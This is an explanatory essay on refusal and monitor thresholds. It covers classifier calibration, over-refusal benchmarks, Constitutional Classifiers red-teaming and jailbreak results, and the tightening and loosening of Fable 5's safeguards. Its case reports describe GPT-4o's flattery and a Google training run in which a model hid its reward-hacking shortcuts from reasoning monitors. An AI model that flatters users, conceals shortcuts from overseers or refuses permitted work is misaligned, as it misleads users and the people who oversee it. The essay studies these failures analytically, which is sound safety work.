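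In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) describe a method for handling missing labels. The system either classifies a prompt or sends it to someone who supplies the true label, and it never learns whether its own classifications were right. It randomly chooses which prompts to send, so the labelled prompts are a fair sample of the whole stream, and the system can use them to estimate how every possible cutoff would have performed.

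The test prompts were either safe or belonged to one of 13 categories of risk. The classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, was 79% accurate on those and 59% accurate on prompts reworded to get past a filter. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, produced somewhat shorter lists of categories than the new method at the same reliability. The new method came close with labels for only about 5% of prompts.

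The method's guarantee is much weaker than its results. With 32 possible cutoffs and the 6,404 reworded prompts in the test, the formula allows the share of correct sets to fall 25 percentage points below the chosen level. For a million prompts, the allowed shortfall drops to 4.7 points, and the share that needs labels falls to 1% of prompts, or 10,000. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of prompts is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their prompts in response to what the monitor does.

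Random checks would also help in the worked example. If 1% of cases are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 harmful ones. About 37 of those would have fallen below the raised cutoff, which is enough to show that something is wrong. But if only one case in 100,000 were harmful, the same sample would usually contain none. For rare and serious misuse, planted test attacks are a more practical way to measure what a monitor misses.

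### Suspending a cutoff

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes responding to too many alerts with a review instead of an automatic change. The system is designed to check the actions of AI assistants that coordinate hospital care, such as sending a patient's records to a nursing home. Each cutoff starts in "shadow mode", in which the system records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. Clinicians who didn't write the rules then judge a sample of cases, with extra ones from near the cutoff. The person responsible for the rules chooses a value and records the reason.

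Once the cutoff is in use, the system tracks signs of alert fatigue, such as how often staff override it. If any of these exceeds a set limit, the cutoff returns to shadow mode until clinicians have reviewed it again. Michigan's hospital similarly switched off its sepsis alerts, but it had not agreed in advance on a procedure for restoring them.

Some parts of the design can't be tuned locally. For instance, the system must record every verdict and can never approve an action while a question about it is unresolved. Cutoffs can change, but only within a declared range, and the software rejects values outside it.

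The design also treats too little friction as a warning, so it prompts a review if the system starts approving everything and the rules haven't changed recently. Under a rule meant only to reduce the burden on staff, approving everything would count as a success.

Suspending a cutoff is safer in ClinGuard than it would be for many AI monitors, because the assistant can't act in shadow mode and people do the work themselves. If a company suspended the monitor on a public chatbot but left the chatbot running, the chatbot would operate without that protection. To follow ClinGuard's approach, the company would have to restrict the chatbot until the review was finished. That would be expensive, so reviewers would be under pressure to finish quickly.

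Nobody has tested the procedure in live care. Wu and colleagues ran the software on stored patient records, and none of the 674 transactions they analysed in detail reached approval, partly because required documents were missing from the data. They have proposed a randomised trial at Duke University's hospitals, in which each unit would start in shadow mode.

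## Refusal thresholds in deployed systems

A separate classifier may block a request to a chatbot, or the model itself may refuse because of how its developer trained it.

Engineers can change a classifier's threshold directly, but a model that learns when to refuse has no such number to adjust. During training, its developer rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones. The model's refusal boundary is a settling point, roughly where the rewards and penalties balance. The developer can move it only by changing the rewards or the training examples and training the model again.

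### Refusals that come from training

OpenAI used to train the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

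For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", a method that grades the answer instead of the user's intent. One reward model scores how safe the answer is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a model can answer a sensitive question in three ways, and its reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A full technical answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, for a reward of 0.27. A general overview scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.60. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.10. Training therefore favours the overview, which would not be an option for a model that could only comply or refuse. A refusal also counts as helpful if the model explains it and suggests alternatives, so the model can still earn some reward when no direct answer is safe.

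A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety sets no limit on harm, unlike constrained training. If more detail raises helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers safety from 1 to 0.95, the reward rises from 0.60 to 0.665, and training favours the less safe answer. The model's boundary therefore depends on how harshly the safety grader marks small violations.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In one pair of models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous prompts, about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, and more helpful. The helpfulness comparison is harder to interpret than the safety one because it counted only answers graded safe, and the two models gave safe answers to different prompts.

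OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The new policy allows general information that the old one would have ruled out, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work. Some of GPT-5's extra helpfulness may therefore come from the looser policy rather than the new training method.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Measured rates of over-refusal depend heavily on the prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals were probably correct, because the prompts were only roughly screened for harmful content.

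Refusal rates are much higher on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 1,319 such prompts in August 2026. The models themselves refused between 6.2% (Claude Opus 5) and 32.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the prompts. Both of these models are made by Anthropic. A classifier stopped another 17.4% of the prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer, which brings its total to 23.6%. Retraining Opus 5 to refuse less would therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of these refusals.

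Trained boundaries are also blurry. When Jordan sent each refused harmless prompt four more times, five of the six models sometimes answered and sometimes refused the same prompt, for roughly 9% to 15% of the prompts. These shares are approximate because they depend on how one counts responses that the two judges disagreed about.

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same protein-design tasks with harmless, borderline and dangerous targets. Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the tasks with dangerous targets, but also 92% of those with harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the tasks with dangerous targets and 3% of those with harmless ones.

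Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 33% to 77%, while refusals of dangerous ones stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a "calibration regression, not a safety improvement". The change made the model less useful to biologists, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dangerous task, so the test could not have shown a safety improvement. A more cautious boundary might also have caught more disguised requests, which the benchmark didn't test. The tasks with dangerous targets also had legitimate research uses, so it isn't obvious that a good model should refuse all of them.

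### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, which serve as the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, describes one classifier for requests and another that checks the model's answer as it appears.

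Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an early prototype of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests.

Anthropic then built a less restrictive version. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, a difference too small to rule out chance. The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the earlier, more restrictive version. In a public demonstration that February, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. Four of them got past the safeguards on all eight questions, and Anthropic judged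 one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

The second version uses two stages. The first scores the model's internal activity during every exchange, which takes little compute. If the score exceeds a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a more capable classifier, which evaluates both the request and the answer. The system then combines the two scores and refuses only if the result is above a second threshold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a case to a manager.

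In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran their classifier system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing every exchange that the first stage escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

The first threshold has to be low because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. If the first stage misses 5% of harmful exchanges, the whole system can catch at most 95%. A false alarm at the first stage only requires some extra computing.

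Anthropic presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues make a fairer comparison in the paper by also rebuilding the older design and measuring its refusals on production traffic. The table shows their results and how often paid testers found a serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

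| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| First two-stage system | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final two-stage system | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Refusals fell by about a third between the first row and the last, and testers found vulnerabilities much less often. Moving the threshold would have improved one column and worsened the other, so if the measurements are right, the classifiers themselves must have improved.

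The evidence on vulnerabilities is thin. Testers of the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but they would still have found one or none about one time in nine. All three newer systems did better than the old one, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, so the programme's results may understate what skilled attackers can do.

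### Claude Fable 5's biology threshold

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately cautious classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system notified the user. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average but would happen for most requests about biology and chemistry.

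Users were affected unevenly around that average. A biology student would have triggered the biology classifier constantly, while a programmer might never have noticed it. *'Access versus catastrophe'*, a news report (Constantin, 2026), describes users whose harmless requests set off the safeguards and whose sessions sometimes stopped mid-task. The blocking became a running joke, with one quip that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made.

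On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an older model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

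### A better classifier or a moved threshold

Users would notice the same improvement whether an 85% cut in fallbacks came from a better classifier or a higher threshold. A better classifier raises fewer false alarms and catches just as much harm, while a higher threshold lets more harmful requests through.

Cutting false alarms by raising the threshold could let through many more harmful requests than cutting them with a better classifier. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful biology requests follow two bell curves with means three standard deviations apart. If the launch classifier flagged 40% of the harmless requests, it would catch 99.7% of the harmful ones. If Anthropic had cut the false alarms to 6% only by raising the threshold, the classifier would have caught 92.6% of the harmful requests and missed about 25 times as many as before. To reach 6% and still catch 99.7%, a new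 classifier would have to separate the two means by 4.3 standard deviations. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to replace these invented ones.

Anthropic describes both improving its biology classifier and moving the boundary at which it blocks requests. Over several weeks, it rewrote the biology constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It says the new classifier is "better at discerning subtle differences" between harmless and dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve good or harmful ends. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving into what it calls the safety margin, a range of requests it had blocked even though they were very likely harmless.

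What the classifier was meant to block also changed. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5, so the classifier was often following its instructions when it stopped a question about a blood test. New instructions that allowed such questions would have reduced fallbacks even if the classifier were no better at recognising danger.

The published evidence shows that the boundary moved. The classifier plausibly improved too, since Anthropic retrained it on more detailed rules, but no measurement confirms this. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The published evidence does not include the catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers each stop on the same test set. That set would need to include disguised requests, because Anthropic warns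 that sophisticated actors make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

Allowing everyday health questions may well have reduced safety only a little. Most of them are nothing like weapons research, so even a mediocre classifier could tell the two apart. The risk comes from harmful requests rewritten to resemble a student's or a doctor's question, and only a test with such requests could measure it.

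The 85% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many fallbacks there were before. Anthropic's two descriptions of it also differ. The August post applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first group would include requests that the classifier was right to stop.

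In the same launch post, Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. It says this is partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards blocked. That part of the reduction comes from a changed rule and is not evidence about the classifier's accuracy.

### Retuning under complaint

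If a developer loosens a threshold whenever users complain and tightens it whenever someone reports a bypass, the threshold will settle where those two pressures balance.

Anthropic tightened and then loosened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within months. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company then loosened the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1.

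The bypass seems to have exposed little that was dangerous. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The classifier still became stricter, as one would expect if outside pressure was setting the threshold, although Anthropic could reasonably answer that it should close a known gap even when the immediate risk is small.

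Anthropic has a reasonable case for starting strict and loosening later. It argues that a broad classifier let people use Fable 5 for other subjects while the research continued, and that waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A false alarm usually gives the user a somewhat weaker answer, while a missed request could help someone build a biological weapon. The safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic had already promised fewer false positives in its launch post, so complaints alone can't explain the August change.

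Critics point out that false alarms can have worse consequences than a weaker answer. Weidener and colleagues note that a single refusal stops the whole job in an automated research pipeline, where each step depends on the one before. A fallback to an older model avoids this only if the older model is allowed to help and can do the work.

Complaints are a poor guide to where a refusal threshold should be, because users report wrongful refusals but not wrongful help. A student whose homework question is refused will complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon won't. Anthropic tries to make up for this by inviting outside researchers to report bypasses and by keeping traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to look for new attacks. Bypass reports still cover only what researchers find, which may differ from what criminals do.

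With a fixed minimum catch rate, as in the earlier example of planted test attacks, complaints could prompt a review without deciding its result. Anthropic may have such a minimum internally, but without published catch rates, outsiders can't tell planned improvements from a slow drift towards whatever users will tolerate.

Anthropic's categories of forbidden work are a weaker fixed reference point, because they can also change. In June, Anthropic listed searching for software vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers block. Fable 5.1 allows it, though writing code to exploit the vulnerabilities is still forbidden. There is a good argument for the change, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, but it shows that a category can go from blocked to allowed within months.

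Users can't complain about a safeguard they don't know is there. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also announced that it would make the model less effective for people who use Claude to develop competing models, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), who quoted the announcement on a blog, believed that these were the first silent interventions Anthropic had announced. A mistaken silent intervention could last a long time, because the person affected might conclude that the model was bad at the task.

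Anthropic has also found ways to reduce complaints without moving the general threshold. The fallback annoys users less than a refusal, and a separate programme gives vetted life scientists a version of the model with looser biology safeguards. If the people with the strongest reasons to complain can apply for access, there is less pressure to loosen the threshold for everyone else. The protection then depends partly on how well Anthropic vets the applicants.

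The fallback model can also change. In June, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August they went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. But if each new fallback model is better at biology than the last, flagged requests will get more useful answers over time, even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same.

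## Case reports of balances that shifted

Training a model on users' reactions can shift other behavior besides its refusal threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a model partly on such reactions, and the model began flattering users.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately. During training, several reward signals scored each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The finished model's behaviour depended on how much weight each signal had.

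OpenAI's written principles discouraged flattery, but nothing in training held it at a target level. The amount of flattery was a settling point, which OpenAI's "primary reward signal" had been keeping low.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. The reward made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary signal's influence.

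A toy model illustrates how changes that look harmless alone can add up. Let f be the amount of flattery. The signals that favour agreeable answers add p × f to the reward, and the primary signal subtracts w × f². The reward is then highest at

f = p / (2w)

Raising p by 20% increases flattery by 20%, and lowering w by 20% increases it by 25%. Doing both increases it by 50%. A team that measured flattery and accepted increases of up to 30% would approve either change alone but reject the two together.

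OpenAI tested the combined model, but it had no launch test for flattery. The model generally did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though staff also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It therefore partly repeated the measurement that OpenAI had just trained the model to improve, so a model that earned more thumbs-ups by flattering people would also do well in the trial.

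OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the updated model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while but hadn't made it an explicit part of these sessions, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company weighed the testers' vague unease against good numbers and launched the update.

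The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides praising users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. That took about a day, by which time some users had received several days of bad advice.

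OpenAI promised to add flattery tests to its launch process and to announce even subtle updates. It had expected this update to be subtle and had not announced it. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if trial results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. That promise matters more than the flattery tests because testers could also catch faults that nobody has thought to measure. None of the promised changes removes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward.

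OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but tentative. The company calls it an early assessment, and its post does not describe any experiment that retrained the model with one change left out at a time.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut like altering a test so that a broken program passes. The reasoning is a useful warning because models often mention these shortcuts in it.

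*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, fell by 61%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

But researchers found otherwise in the model's solutions. According to Google's safety report on the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common during the run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

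These figures give a rough picture of what happened to the shortcuts themselves, if their number rose in line with the 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |

By this estimate, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while the shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstated the decline even in mentioned shortcuts.

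The penalty depended on how many shortcuts the model both used and mentioned, so training could lower it by reducing either the number used or the share mentioned. Giving up a shortcut that works means losing the reward it earns, while leaving out a sentence about it loses little or no reward. The incentive to mention fewer shortcuts was therefore stronger than the incentive to use fewer.

A controller regulates its reading, even when that differs from the true value. The faulty lake gauge was off by a constant 5, so an operator who discovered the error could subtract it. In Google's run, training made the reading increasingly inaccurate, so no constant correction could have fixed it.

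The researchers could detect the problem because they measured the model's solutions as well as its reasoning and could compare the two. They also had a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the grader. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first one. It is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, since reinforcement learning can teach a model new shortcuts even without a penalty on its reasoning.

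The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google uses it to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can still penalise shortcuts that appear in the solutions. This has a similar weakness, because training will favour shortcuts the checker misses. But the penalty doesn't directly distort the reasoning, which remains a separate source of evidence.

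### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its tail surfaces to push against, and a typical flight lasted about 12 minutes. The air thickened quickly on the way down, so the gain of its controls (how far the tail moved in response to a given error in the plane's rotation) could be right at one moment and much too high soon afterwards.

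Two of the three X-15s had controllers with fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that adjusted its own gain without measuring the surrounding air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly, a sign that the plane was close to instability. It lowered the gain if the trembling exceeded a preset level, varying the gain within set limits to keep the trembling at that level.

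The system flew 65 times. Pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain controllers in dense air and more highly in thin air, where it damped unwanted motion sooner. The gain often strayed from its ideal value, usually without the pilot noticing. Pilots also generally didn't notice when electronic parts failed, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. The compensation made the plane easier to fly, but some pilots were uneasy that it hid familiar warning cues, such as the change in the feel of the stick as the plane slowed down. Warnings are lost in a similar way when the body's blood pressure sensors reset.

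Large or rapid commands could saturate the electronics, which masked the small trembling that the controller used to set its gain. The controller then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. With the gain too high, the tail surfaces swung back and forth until they reached their maximum speed, and the oscillation sustained itself. Windup also begins when a control reaches its limit, but here the controller had lost the signal it needed to correct itself.

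The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a violent pitch oscillation could leave the pilot unable to control roll. This had briefly happened on at least one flight before the last.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines how the controller might have contributed to the crash and how a modern one might have performed. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes the order of events and a simulation.

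On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying at about 85,000 feet when an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls, and he switched to backups. A planned manoeuvre to rock the wings went too far, and the plane's nose began to drift off course. At the top of the climb, 266,000 feet, it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. The drift paused, then continued during the descent until the plane was pointing at right angles to its flight path, and it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

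Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the plane was diving upside down. The controller began to oscillate and prevented further recovery. The X-15-3 broke apart at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off course, left its planned path and went into a spin, and the controller's gain oscillated. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same fault.

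The new controller started from fixed gains that engineers had calculated in advance for ten points along the flight, and added adaptive adjustments to them. It also allowed for the limits of the tail surfaces and capped how far its adaptive parameters could move.

Dydek and colleagues simulated one fault, which can't support their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers. They had no recorded data from the crash, so they chose a fault that could reproduce much of what happened. In the simulation, the wing-rocking wasn't excessive and the plane never came out of its spin, whereas Adams's plane did. The fault they chose is only a possible cause of the crash.

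There were also problems besides the controller. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the official investigation found that technical and aerodynamic problems had added to Adams's workload and that vertigo had contributed. Vertigo would explain why he didn't notice the drift in heading. The investigators recommended a heading display in the control room so that people on the ground could see such a drift too.

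Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) re-examined the crash in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, using reconstructed flight data. They found that failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the plane's motion, and they also blamed oversights in the design of the cockpit systems. The oscillation after the spin may have removed Adams's last chance of recovery, but a better gain rule wouldn't necessarily have kept him out of the spin.

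### What three cases can establish

One case is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. The GPT-4o case shows that a model can pass its standard tests and please trial users and still not be ready to launch. Google's run shows that a model can talk less about shortcuts without taking fewer of them.

Cases can also show how a failure happens, some more convincingly than others. Google had a second run for comparison, and Dydek and colleagues reproduced many of the events in a simulation, but OpenAI's account rests mainly on its staff's judgement of what had changed.

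These cases give, at best, a rough idea of how often such failures happen. The X-15-3 had one fatal accident in 65 flights with the adaptive controller, or 1.5%. If each flight carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04% to 8%. The same calculation is impossible for the AI cases without knowing how many comparable updates and training runs went well, or went wrong without anyone noticing.

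Sudden failures are also more likely to become case reports than slow ones. GPT-4o changed for everyone within two days, so users could compare it with the model they remembered. If it had become just as flattering gradually over two years, the change might never have been rolled back or reported.

OpenAI's testers were right to feel uneasy about this update, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable their impressions are. They may have felt the same about other updates that turned out fine. Their impressions serve as a monitor whose false-positive rate is unknown. Giving testers more power to stop a launch still seems sensible, because a delay usually does less harm than a bad release.

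The cases give the least evidence on whether a fixed setting would have done better. Only the X-15-3 had a controller that adjusted a setting automatically. OpenAI's staff chose the new mix of rewards themselves. Google applied a penalty to the wrong text, which could have caused the same trouble whether the penalty's size was fixed or adjustable.

Even the X-15 comparison is inconclusive. Dydek and colleagues tested one adaptive controller against another, not against a fixed gain. The three planes made nearly 200 flights and had one fatal accident, which happened to the plane with the adaptive controller. If every flight had been equally dangerous, there would still have been about a one in three chance of the accident happening to that plane.
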